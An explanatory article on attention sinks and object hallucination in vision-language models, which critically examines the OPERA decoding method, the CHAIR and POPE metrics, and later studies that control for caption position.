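# Attention sinks, summary tokens and object hallucination in vision-language models

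## What are attention sinks and object hallucination?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. It processes both as sequences of tokens, where a text token is a word or a piece of a word and an image token is a vector that represents part of the image. When asked to describe a photograph, these models sometimes mention objects that are not in it, an error called object hallucination.

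Since 2023, several research groups have tried to trace object hallucination to attention, the operation by which each token gathers information from the tokens before it. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) observed in *OPERA* that hallucinated content often begins soon after a low-content token, such as a full stop, that later tokens attend to heavily. Other groups found image tokens that receive heavy attention whatever the user asks. Both kinds of token resemble attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content, which researchers had already described in text-only models.

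### From picture to caption

Most of these models have three parts: a visual encoder, a projector and a large language model (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *See What You Are Told*). The encoder, often a pretrained network such as CLIP, turns the picture into a set of vectors. The projector converts those vectors into the kind the language model uses for words, and the converted vectors are called image tokens. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that appears in much of this research, produces 576 tokens per image, while InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 compress the picture into 32.

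The language model then processes one long sequence. System text (the developer's standing instructions) comes first, followed by the image tokens, the user's question, and the answer, which is generated one token at a time. Each token can use information only from itself and the tokens before it. Every later token can therefore use information from the first token of the system text, and the image tokens have the same internal vectors whatever the question is, because they come before it.

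At each step the language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time. Beam search keeps several candidate texts at once, extends each of them, and returns the one with the best total score. The two methods can produce different texts within two tokens. Suppose "a" has probability 0.5 and "the" 0.4, but the most probable token after "a" has probability 0.3 and the most probable token after "the" has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "a" and ends with a pair that has probability 0.15, while beam search with two candidates finds the pair that has probability 0.36.

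### The attention formula

Attention runs in many layers, and within each layer in several parallel units called heads. In each head, every token's internal vector yields three new vectors through learned linear maps: a query, a key and a value. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer architecture, gives the rule for combining them. For token $i$ looking back at token $j$:

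$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ measures how well the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$. Scaling by a factor based on $d_k$, the dimension of the key vectors, keeps the scores in a workable range. The fraction is the softmax function, and its output $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share of its attention, from 0 to 1, that token $i$ gives to token $j$.

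Exponentials are always positive and the denominator is the sum of the numerators, so one token's attention weights are all positive and sum to 1. A head that specialises in linking verbs to their subjects, for example, must still distribute a total weight of 1 when the current token is a comma. Putting more weight on one token always leaves less for the others.

A weight is only half of the product, though. What token $i$ receives from token $j$ is the weight times the transformed content of $j$, and *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed measuring the size of that product, the attention contribution, in place of the weight alone. Take a token that gives weight 0.6 to a neighbour whose content has size 0.5, and weight 0.1 to another whose content has size 10. The contributions are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. An attention map, which plots only weights, would show the first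 neighbour as a bright spot and the second as a faint one, although the faint one passes on more than three times as much. (Size is itself a rough measure, since contributions are vectors and can cancel.)

Removing the small contributor from the sum multiplies the remaining weights by 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. The faint neighbour's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.25, and its contribution from 1.0 to 2.5. A token that passes on almost nothing can therefore have a large effect by keeping the other weights low.

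### Sinks in text-only models

Researchers first noticed sinks through that effect. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted chatbots to run on endless text while keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. They fed Llama-2-13B a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, perplexity rose to 5,158. With the book's first four tokens plus the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the words had hardly mattered. The researchers named such tokens attention sinks and attributed them to the softmax, which has to put spare attention weight somewhere. They argued that it goes to the opening tokens because nearly every later token can attend to them.

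In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured how common attention sinks are. They counted a head as having a sink when the first token received more than 0.3 of the attention on average. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% on strings of random tokens. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions barely changed the share (from 92.5% to 92.9% in LLaMA2-7B), so a vision-language model built on a pretrained language model very probably inherits its sinks. They also trained models with sigmoid attention, in which weights need not sum to 1, and found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters. This is good evidence for the spare-weight explanation, though they call that explanation only partial.

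One particular token receives so much attention weight because of its internal vector. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a handful of entries in these vectors are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B the largest is around 2,600 against a median of 0.2, and the extreme values always fall in dimensions 1415 and 2533. Before each attention step the model normalises the vector, which leaves almost every entry near zero except those two. The resulting key then aligns with most queries. Gu and colleagues confirmed that this alignment produces the high attention score. The first token's key is unusually short, but it aligns so closely with other tokens' queries that its score is still the highest. The cause of these massive activations was unclear until recently. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation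 Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace them to a single channel in the input of one feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Once that channel's value passes a threshold, the block's output contains the extreme values.

Which tokens carry massive activations depends on the model. Sun and colleagues found them only on the starting token in LLaMA2-13B, and on the starting token and the first full stop or line break in LLaMA2-7B. In Mistral-7B and Mixtral, they also appear on other punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of". The LLaMA2-7B result is relevant to vision-language models because LLaVA-1.5-7B builds on LLaMA-2. If later tokens attend heavily to the full stop after the third sentence of a caption, massive activations may not be the reason, since in LLaMA2-7B only the first full stop in the sequence has them.

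Researchers disagree somewhat about what a sink contributes to the attention output. Gu and colleagues describe its key as a fixed bias that absorbs extra attention weight, and its value as contributing almost nothing. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens. Sun and colleagues split the attention output in LLaMA2-7B into the part from sinks and the part from all other tokens. The sink part was nearly identical at every position and similar across inputs, which makes it roughly a constant, though not necessarily zero. A small constant would fit both accounts.

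Setting four massive activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B sent perplexity to infinity and cut average accuracy on five question sets from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their usual average values had no measurable effect. So the model needs these activations but does not use them to carry information about the particular input. The experiment does not show whether the model needs the sink's value or its large share of the attention weights, since zeroing the activations presumably destroys both.

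In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) offer a reason why training would favour attention sinks. Attention blends vectors, and many layers of blending can make tokens too similar, a problem they call over-mixing. A head that puts most of its weight on a nearly empty token leaves the current token mostly unchanged.

Researchers define "sink" in different ways. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines it as a token that receives very high attention and carries little information. *SAGE* (Shukla and Kira, 2026) uses a list of punctuation marks and connecting words, and treats each one as a sink whenever the model generates it. The survey's definition is awkward for image tokens, because calling a heavily attended one a sink would assume that it carries little information, which should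 be tested by experiment. It is safer to call any token a sink if it receives high attention regardless of the content or the question, and to measure its contribution separately.

### Counting objects that are not there

Object hallucination predates current vision-language models. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) studied small captioning networks, one of which described a woman on a cell phone as sitting on a bench that wasn't there. The networks that hallucinated more tended to make the errors a text-only predictor would make, such as adding a fork to a plate of broccoli. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) found something similar in newer systems. Roughly half of the hallucinated objects in an image were among the ten most frequent objects in COCO, the photograph collection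 behind much of the models' instruction data. Patterns in language and training data are therefore alternatives to any explanation based on attention.

Rohrbach and colleagues also introduced the usual yardstick, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with at least one hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all mentioned objects}}$$

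The calculation covers the 80 object categories that COCO annotates. A program uses a list of synonyms to match the caption's words to those categories ("player" counts as "person"), then checks them against the objects that human annotators outlined or mentioned in their own captions. The caption with the bench names a person, a phone and a bench, so its CHAIR_I is one third, and CHAIR_S counts the whole caption as hallucinated. Invented objects outside the 80 categories are not counted. Huang and colleagues swap the two formulas in *OPERA*. Their description in words and the pattern of their results both fit the standard order, which later papers such as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) give correctly, so this looks like a writing error that did not affect the calculation.

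Longer captions tend to score worse. For CHAIR_S part of the reason is plain arithmetic, because one error spoils a whole caption. If each mention had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 14% of captions with three objects would contain an error, and 40% of captions with ten. Li and colleagues saw large shifts when they merely changed the request from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image":

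| Model | Average length, short caption | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) | Average length, brief description | CHAIR_S (%) | CHAIR_I (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 35.8 | 25.4 | 14.8 | 98.5 | 76.8 | 30.2 |
| LLaVA | 64.3 | 32.7 | 10.5 | 90.7 | 62.7 | 18.8 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.6 | 15.0 | 11.1 | 45.7 | 36.2 | 18.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 116.2 | 31.5 | 9.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 7.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 |

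Length is not everything. MiniGPT-4 wrote the longest descriptions of all and still hallucinated far less than mPLUG-Owl or LLaVA.

CHAIR_I divides by the number of object mentions, so a longer caption does not automatically raise it, yet like CHAIR_S it rises with length. Huang and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding and found a CHAIR_S of 20.6% and a CHAIR_I of 6.2% with a limit of 64 new tokens, and 45.0% and 14.7% with a limit of 512. Greedy decoding writes the same opening under either limit, so if the images were the same, more than 14.7% of the objects named after the first 64 tokens must be wrong. This may be because the model names the obvious objects first and the doubtful ones later, or because it relies more on its own text as the caption grows.

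A method can therefore lower CHAIR by making the model write shorter or more cautious captions, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions. The decoding rule also affects the score. In the 512-token runs by Huang and colleagues, switching from greedy decoding to beam search with five candidates lowered InstructBLIP's CHAIR_I from 23.7% to 15.8% but raised LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 45.0% to 48.8%. A method that modifies beam search, such as OPERA, needs to be compared with plain beam search.

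Li and colleagues built POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as an alternative to CHAIR, which they thought was too sensitive to the wording of the request and too dependent on hand-written matching rules. POPE asks yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or, in the "adversarial" setting, from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a version that uses 500 images from each of three datasets and asks six questions per image in each setting, for a total of 27,000 questions.

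Researchers usually report POPE results as accuracy or as F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that were right) and recall (the share of objects present that got a "yes"). F1 can be misleading, because a model that answers "yes" to everything has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. MultiModal-GPT did almost exactly this in the random setting, with an F1 of 66.68% and an accuracy of 50.03%, about the same as random guessing.

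## What did the OPERA study see before hallucinated objects?

Huang and colleagues examined attention maps of captions that vision-language models had written. In such a map, each row represents one token and each column a token it can attend to. Some columns were bright almost all the way down because nearly every later token attended heavily to the same earlier one. These columnar attention patterns often fell on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops and quotation marks, and hallucinated content often started soon after them.

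In one example, InstructBLIP captions a photograph of a young man on a skateboard jumping over a tree trunk in a residential area. One sentence ends with "away from him", and the next reads "Additionally, there are two cars parked in the area". The cars are hallucinated, and "cars" is the sixth token after the full stop. Huang and colleagues then counted hallucinations in 100 images for each of four models (InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra) and reported that the hallucinations often start within ten tokens of a columnar pattern.

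A column becomes visible only after several later tokens have attended to the same token, and by then the caption may already include the hallucinated object. In the skateboard example, the full stop comes before the mention of cars, but the column forms at about the same time as the cars are mentioned.

### The proposed explanation

Huang and colleagues call the heavily attended tokens summary tokens, and explain the hallucinations as follows:

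1. A full stop gathers the main content of the text before it into its own internal vector.
2. The tokens of the next sentence attend strongly to that nearby full stop and neglect the image tokens, which are far back at the start of the sequence.
3. One vector cannot hold everything in the picture and the text so far, so some image information fades each time the caption passes through a summary token.
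4. With little image information left, the model produces words that often go together in its training data. If the previous sentence mentioned a road, it adds cars.

Huang and colleagues hypothesize that the full stop gathers content. They report no direct measurement of what it gathers or how much image information fades along the way. Every later token can still attend to the image tokens directly, so their explanation works only if attention to the full stop reduces attention to the image. A bright column does mean that other tokens receive less weight, but those could be the other words in the caption.

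An ordinary attention sink would produce the same bright column in an attention map as a token that holds a lot of useful information about the caption. The two have very different implications for hallucination, but the map shows only weights, so it cannot distinguish them.

The researchers did not think that summary tokens explain every hallucination. The failures they list for their method include cases where a model confuses objects of similar shape or colour, or cannot make out a low-resolution image.

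### Anchors in text models

The idea that a few tokens collect information for later use came from research on text. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied in-context learning, where a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt. A prompt might contain one film review followed by "Positive", another followed by "Negative", and a new review for the model to label. They tested GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on classifying sentiment, question types, news topics and emotions.

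The researchers traced the flow of information by multiplying each attention weight by a gradient, which measures how much changing that weight would affect the model's error. The strongest flow ran from the text of each example to its label word in the early layers, and from the label words to the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer, in the later layers. They called the label words anchors.

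They then tested this by intervening in the models' attention, this time also using the larger GPT-J. When they set the label words' attention to all earlier text to zero in the first five layers, the models' answers changed a lot. Doing the same in the last five layers, or to randomly chosen other words, made little difference. In the deep layers, the label that received more attention from the last position also tended to be the model's answer. This link scored close to 0.8 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

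This is good evidence for anchors in that setting, but captions are different. A label word such as "Positive" has a meaning and is one of the possible answers, so attending to it has an obvious use, while a full stop has neither property. Anchors also seem to help the text models. When Wang and colleagues learned a separate adjustment for the attention on each label word, accuracy rose by 16.7% on average. Huang and colleagues borrow the idea that information collects in a few tokens and claim that in captions this causes errors, but they do not report a blocking test for full stops like the one for label words.

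### Errors rise along the caption anyway

If image information fades at each summary token, text that follows more of them should contain more hallucinations. Huang and colleagues tested this on 5,000 randomly chosen COCO images. They cut the models' long captions at the summary tokens and calculated CHAIR_S and CHAIR_I for each piece. Both scores were higher for later pieces, and they took this as proof of the explanation.

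A piece with five summary tokens before it also comes late in the caption. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), which Huang and colleagues cite, had already divided each object's position in the caption by the caption's length and found that hallucinated objects cluster towards the end. It proposed that earlier errors and growing uncertainty gradually lead the model into more errors, an explanation that does not involve summary tokens. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* found the same pattern in a dataset of 16,000 InstructBLIP captions in which people had marked the errors, so the pattern does not depend on CHAIR's word matching.

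In the more recent *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, Han, Cho and Hong (2026) split 1,500 captions that LLaVA-1.5 generated with greedy decoding into 4,989 sentences, using sentence-ending punctuation, and counted errors in them without using attention maps.

| Sentence in the caption | Object mentions that are hallucinated (%) | Sentences naming an object that contain a hallucinated one (%) |
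|---|---|---|
| First | 4.12 | 6.67 |
| Second | 6.81 | 10.47 |
| Third | 9.74 | 13.60 |
| Fourth or later | 17.92 | 19.90 |

Full stops are typical summary tokens, so this is close to a repeat of the test on 5,000 images. It has the same ambiguity, because the hallucination rate could rise either because more full stops precede each sentence or because the sentence comes later in the caption. But the first row shows that about one object mention in 24 is already wrong in the opening sentence, where an earlier full stop can't be the cause.

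Part of the rise could also come from differences between captions, since only longer captions have a fifth or sixth piece, and a model may write longer captions for crowded or confusing pictures. Comparing objects within one caption removes this problem. *IKOD* (2025) did so on 500 COCO captions and found that hallucinated mentions came later than correct ones in all eight models it covered, by 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points. The link between later position and hallucination therefore holds within captions, and an explanation based on summary tokens has to account for something beyond it.

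A fairer test would compare objects at the same position, say around the fortieth token, where some follow one long sentence and others follow three short ones. If summary tokens contribute to hallucination, the objects after three full stops should be hallucinated more often. Huang and colleagues do not report such a comparison, and a published one is hard to find.

### How many tokens are near a full stop?

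The finding that hallucinations often start within ten tokens of a column has a similar problem. How much we can learn from it depends on how many tokens of any kind are that close to a column.

Suppose, for illustration, that a boundary token such as a full stop comes every 8 tokens, and that an object counts as "near" a boundary if it appears within five tokens after it. Then 5 in every 8 tokens are near a boundary, so if 100 hallucinated objects landed at random places in the text, about 62 would be near one. A chart would show most hallucinations just after boundary tokens, even though the two were unrelated. With a window of ten tokens, every token after the first boundary would count as near.

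The LLaVA-1.5 captions that Han and colleagues analysed averaged 3.326 sentences. In a separate speed test on 200 images, with a limit of 64 tokens, the model's captions averaged 63.48 tokens. If the two sets of captions were about equally long, a sentence has roughly 19 tokens, and the ten tokens after each full stop make up a little over half of the text after the first sentence. So if half of the hallucinated objects in that text began within ten tokens after a full stop, that would be no more than expected by chance. This is a rough figure for one model. The true rate for columnar patterns could be higher, because quotation marks can also have them, or lower, because some full stops may not.

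Captions also tend to introduce objects near the start of a sentence, often with a stock phrase. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* notes that LLaVA-1.5 habitually opens with "This image features" and continues with "In addition to". Correct objects also tend to appear early in sentences. In a caption that Huang and colleagues print to show LLaVA-1.5 hallucinating, the second sentence starts "The bowl is placed on a dining table". The same words appear in the improved caption from their own method, so they are presumably correct.

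Huang and colleagues do not report how often correct objects begin within ten tokens of a columnar pattern, and a published figure is hard to find. If 70% of both hallucinated and correct objects did, the pattern would not help tell them apart. If the shares were 70% for hallucinated objects and 50% for correct ones, the pattern would be a useful warning sign, though not proof of a cause. The figure for correct objects could be calculated from the same captions and attention maps.

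### Studies that take position into account

Some later studies control for position, but they examine other kinds of attention. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods for detecting hallucinated objects from a model's internal signals or output probabilities with a baseline that used only the object's position in the caption. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a randomly chosen hallucinated object as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 50%. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position alone scored 83.2%, or 84.6% when divided by the length of the caption. The best of the seven methods scored 83.4%.

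That best method, the Prelim Attention Score, adds up the attention that an object's token gives to the caption text before it. It therefore measures fairly directly how much the model relies on its own words, which is half of what Huang and colleagues blame for hallucination. To find out what drives the score, Chen and colleagues took objects from the fifth sentence onwards and deleted every complete sentence before them. The score fell sharply. They then replaced those sentences with filler unrelated to the image, which kept the object in roughly the same place. By comparing the two changes, they attributed about 98% of the fall to position. Replacing the image with a blank grey one, while keeping the original caption, hardly affected how well the method worked.

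In LLaVA-1.5-13B, total attention to earlier text adds little to position for detecting hallucinated objects. Combining position with this score and a similar one based on image attention did not meaningfully improve on position alone. This is evidence against a simple version of the summary-token explanation, in which hallucinated objects stand out because they rely more on the text. But the score sums attention over all the earlier words, so it would miss an effect specific to one full stop. Deleting sentences also deletes their full stops, so some of what Chen and colleagues attribute to position could be due to summary tokens.

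In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) found that correct objects get more image attention than hallucinated ones on average in LLaVA-1.5-7B. When objects at the same caption position are compared, however, hallucinated objects get as much or more at most positions. The average is misleading because image attention falls along the caption for both kinds of object, and hallucinated objects come later. Huang and colleagues' explanation relies partly on a fall in image attention, which evidently happens for correct objects too.

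Two experiments suggest that hallucinations appear late in captions in large part because the model has less left to describe by then. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) cropped 500 COCO images to a central square of about a third of the original area, and hallucinations came earlier in the captions. Cropping adds no full stops to a caption, so extra summary tokens cannot explain the shift. Zheng and colleagues argue that the model runs out of objects it can recognise sooner but keeps writing to make the description look complete. Hallucinations also came earlier when they put descriptive sentences into the prompt and asked for other details, but this result is harder to interpret because the added sentences contain full stops.

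Chen and colleagues asked models to describe the least obvious, smallest or hardest-to-see things first and the prominent ones afterwards. Hallucinations appeared much earlier in LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions, and the Prelim Attention Score dropped to nearly random performance. The size of the shift varied between models. This result fits the idea that models usually name obvious objects first and doubtful ones later, in which case full stops would accumulate before hallucinated objects without causing them.

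Zheng and colleagues also gave the models five different prompts for each image. About 30% of the hallucinated objects appeared in only one of the five answers, so most recurred even though the wording before them had changed. This suggests that the cause is more likely to be the picture, or the model's associations with it, than any particular summary token. However, neither group measured attention to full stops, so summary tokens could still make an error more likely where the model is already unsure.

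## How does OPERA's decoding method work, and how much does it help?

Huang and colleagues designed OPERA on the reasoning that if a model hallucinates because it relies on a full stop and neglects the image, steering the decoder away from words that attend heavily to that full stop should reduce hallucinations. The name stands for Over-trust Penalty and Retrospection-Allocation, the method's two parts. The penalty lowers the score of continuations that add to a columnar attention pattern, and retrospection-allocation deletes recent text when the penalty has come too late.

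OPERA runs on top of beam search with five candidate texts. It needs no training and doesn't change the model's parameters, but it reads the attention weights at every step, so it only works when the user can access them. The experiments date from 2023 and use the same four models as the study of attention maps, all in their 7-billion-parameter versions.

### The penalty

At each step, OPERA takes the five most probable next tokens for each of the five candidate texts, which gives 25 possible continuations. It runs them through the model to get the new token's attention weights, and then computes a penalty:

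1. It cuts a square window out of the attention map, covering only recently generated tokens. The image tokens and the user's prompt lie outside the window.
2. For each pair of tokens in the window, it keeps the largest weight that any head assigns, and then normalises the weights again.
3. It multiplies every weight by 50.
4. It multiplies the scaled weights in each column together, from the column's own token down to the newest one.
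5. The largest of these products becomes the penalty.

Because of step 2, a single head can create a bright column. The language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 heads per layer, and if one attends heavily to a full stop while the other 31 barely attend to it, the window still contains the high value. The published formulas do not specify a layer.

In symbols, with $\alpha_{ij}$ as the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ and $t$ as the newest token:

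$$\phi = \max_{j} \prod_{i=j}^{t} \sigma\,\alpha_{ij}, \qquad p(x_t) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{logit}(x_t) - \lambda\,\phi\big)$$

A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. By default, the scale factor $\sigma$ is 50 and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 1.

Suppose a column contains the weights 0.10, 0.08 and 0.12. Multiplying each by the scaling factor of 50 gives 5, 4 and 6, so the penalty is 5 × 4 × 6 = 120. In a column with three weights of 0.01, each becomes 0.5, and the product is only 0.125. Because 50 × 0.02 = 1, each extra row increases the product if its weight is above 0.02 and decreases it if its weight is below 0.02. A longer column can therefore have a larger penalty even if its weights are smaller. For example, ten weights of 0.04 give 2¹⁰ = 1,024, more than eight times the penalty for the first column.

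Continuations of the same text share every row of the window except the last, so their penalties differ only by how much the new token attends to the column. In the column above, the first two rows contribute 5 × 4 = 20. A continuation that gives the full stop 0.12 of its attention gets a penalty of 20 × 6 = 120, while one that gives it 0.05 gets 20 × 2.5 = 50. In a softmax, this gap of 70 logits multiplies the odds by about $e^{70}$, a 31-digit number, so the second continuation is favored however much more probable the first was before the penalty. As printed, the formula therefore rules out whichever continuation attends most to the column, and only the restriction to the five most probable tokens prevents it from selecting an absurd word.

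The published formula puts no upper limit on the product. The documentation for Huang and colleagues' code lists four OPERA settings (the scale factor, the rollback threshold, the number of candidates per text and the penalty weight) and no cap, so any limit would have to be inside the decoding function. This affects how to interpret the ablations below, because a penalty capped at 2, say, would have only a small effect on the model's word choices, while an uncapped penalty of 120 would override them.

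### The rollback

A column forms late, so by the time the penalty is large, all the candidate texts may already contain the same hallucinated object, which no choice of next token can remove.

To deal with this, OPERA records which column had the largest product at each of the most recent tokens. If the same column appears in this record at least 15 times, OPERA treats its token as a summary token, deletes everything after it, and picks a different next token from the candidates. It can return to the same place up to five times, and after that it goes back one token further. Apart from that extra step back, the rollback point can only stay where it is or move forward through the caption.

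Suppose a sentence ends at token 20 and the next one begins "In the background, there are several cars". If the full stop's column has the highest score for 15 tokens, OPERA returns to token 20 and has to begin the new sentence with something other than "In". LLaVA-1.5's sentences have roughly 19 tokens, by the estimate in the previous section, so a rollback to a full stop would typically delete most of a sentence. OPERA forces only the first token to differ from the deleted text, and the model writes the rest as usual. OPERA does not check either version against the image.

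The extra continuations and rewrites slow decoding. For faster decoding, the documentation suggests one candidate per text instead of five, and a rollback threshold of 25 instead of 15. With one candidate, the penalty has no alternative next word to promote, at least in the published formula. It could still affect which of the five texts gets the best total score, but the documentation gives no hallucination scores for this setting.

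### Results on captions

Huang and colleagues asked each model to "Please describe this image in detail" for 500 COCO images and calculated CHAIR with output limits of 512 and 64 new tokens. Each cell in the table below gives CHAIR_S, then CHAIR_I, in per cent.

| Model | Token limit | Greedy | Beam search | OPERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 512 | 58.8 / 23.7 | 55.6 / 15.8 | 46.4 / 14.2 |
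| MiniGPT-4 | 512 | 31.8 / 9.9 | 30.6 / 9.5 | 26.2 / 9.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 512 | 45.0 / 14.7 | 48.8 / 13.9 | 44.6 / 12.8 |
| Shikra | 512 | 55.8 / 15.4 | 50.4 / 13.3 | 36.2 / 12.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 64 | 30.0 / 14.5 | 21.4 / 7.2 | 16.6 / 6.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 64 | 24.2 / 8.2 | 23.6 / 7.8 | 22.6 / 8.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 64 | 20.6 / 6.2 | 18.8 / 5.9 | 14.2 / 5.2 |
| Shikra | 64 | 22.0 / 7.0 | 20.2 / 6.4 | 14.2 / 5.9 |

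OPERA has the lowest CHAIR_S in all eight rows. Its CHAIR_I is the lowest in six of them, ties with beam search's for MiniGPT-4 at 512 tokens, and is worse than beam search's for MiniGPT-4 at 64 tokens.

OPERA's gain varies a lot between models. With 500 images, each caption accounts for 0.2 percentage points of CHAIR_S. For Shikra at 512 tokens, OPERA produced 71 fewer captions with an error than beam search did, which is far more than chance would explain. For LLaVA-1.5, it produced 21 fewer than beam search but only two fewer than greedy decoding, so it mostly reversed the increase in errors from beam search. The two-caption gap is 0.4 points, which is no evidence of a difference, because a CHAIR_S of 45% measured on 500 captions has a standard error of about 2.2 points. OPERA does better on LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_I, which falls from 14.7% with greedy decoding to 12.8%.

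The size of OPERA's improvement also depends on the baseline. The improvement of about 35% on Shikra that Huang and colleagues mention is relative to DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts the outputs of a model's later and earlier layers. DoLa's CHAIR_S on Shikra was 55.8%, the same as greedy decoding's. The improvement over beam search, which OPERA modifies, is 28%.

The two token limits provide a rough test of Huang and colleagues' rationale for OPERA. Longer captions contain more full stops, so if summary tokens cause hallucinations, OPERA should help more at 512 tokens than at 64. It does for MiniGPT-4, where CHAIR_S falls by 14% relative to beam search at 512 tokens and by 4% at 64. For LLaVA-1.5, however, it falls by 9% at 512 tokens and 24% at 64. InstructBLIP also gains proportionally more in short captions, and Shikra gains about the same in both. These results don't refute the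 explanation, since 64-token captions still contain two or three full stops, but it is hard to see why LLaVA-1.5 would benefit less where the supposed cause is more common.

CHAIR only covers 80 kinds of object, so Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge captions sentence by sentence against detailed human descriptions of images from the Visual Genome dataset. This test counts wrong colours, numbers and positions as well as absent objects. The share of hallucinated sentences was about 30% lower with OPERA than with greedy decoding. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, also compared captions from OPERA and beam search side by side. It scored OPERA's captions up to 27.5% higher for correctness and about the same for detail.

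The method does not seem to make the writing worse. On 1,000 images with LLaVA-1.5, its captions had a perplexity of 11.67 under GPT-2, compared with 11.11 for beam search and 12.72 for greedy decoding, and GPT-4 gave their grammar the same score as that of the beam search captions. Scores on two general benchmarks, MMBench and MME, did not drop either.

### Results on yes/no questions

On POPE, the gain over beam search is small for three of the four models. The table gives the average F1 over the random, popular and adversarial settings.

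| Model | Greedy | Beam search | OPERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 80.0 | 84.4 | 84.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.5 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 82.2 | 84.9 | 85.4 |
| Shikra | 81.1 | 82.5 | 82.7 |

Huang and colleagues attribute this to how short the answers are. A reply such as "Yes, there is a chair in the image" ends before a columnar pattern can become prominent, and they list answers of under ten tokens as a limitation of the method.

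OPERA's formulas imply that it can do little on POPE, which scores whether the model answers "Yes" or "No". That is normally the first word, so the window contains no earlier generated token that could be drawing heavy attention. The rollback cannot fire in a ten-token answer either, because it needs 15 wins. Most of the improvement over greedy decoding evidently comes from beam search, which accounts for 2.7 of LLaVA-1.5's 3.2 points. However, MiniGPT-4 gained 3.0 points over beam search, which the summary-token explanation does not obviously explain.

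The scores for each setting, which Huang and colleagues published with their code, are more informative than the average. In all three settings, LLaVA-1.5 with OPERA recognised 88.8% of the objects that were present. Its accuracy was 89.4% when the absent objects were chosen at random and 79.1% in the adversarial setting, where they are objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. Half of the questions are about absent objects, so these figures imply that the model wrongly answered "yes" to about 10% of those questions in the random setting and about 31% in the adversarial setting.

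The adversarial errors are the same kind of mistake as adding cars to a caption because it mentions a road. Huang and colleagues attribute such errors in captions to summary tokens, but here the model makes them in its first word, with no summary token before it. Associations from training are evidently enough to cause these errors on their own, though summary tokens might still make them more frequent in long captions.

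### Which part of the method helps

Huang and colleagues also tested OPERA with one part switched off and with different settings, and reported results for 512-token captions. With the penalty alone, CHAIR_S was 48.2% for InstructBLIP, 27.4% for MiniGPT-4, 45.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and 41.8% for Shikra. Adding the rollback lowered these scores by 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 5.6 points, respectively. The penalty provides most of the gain in every model, and the rollback matters mainly for Shikra.

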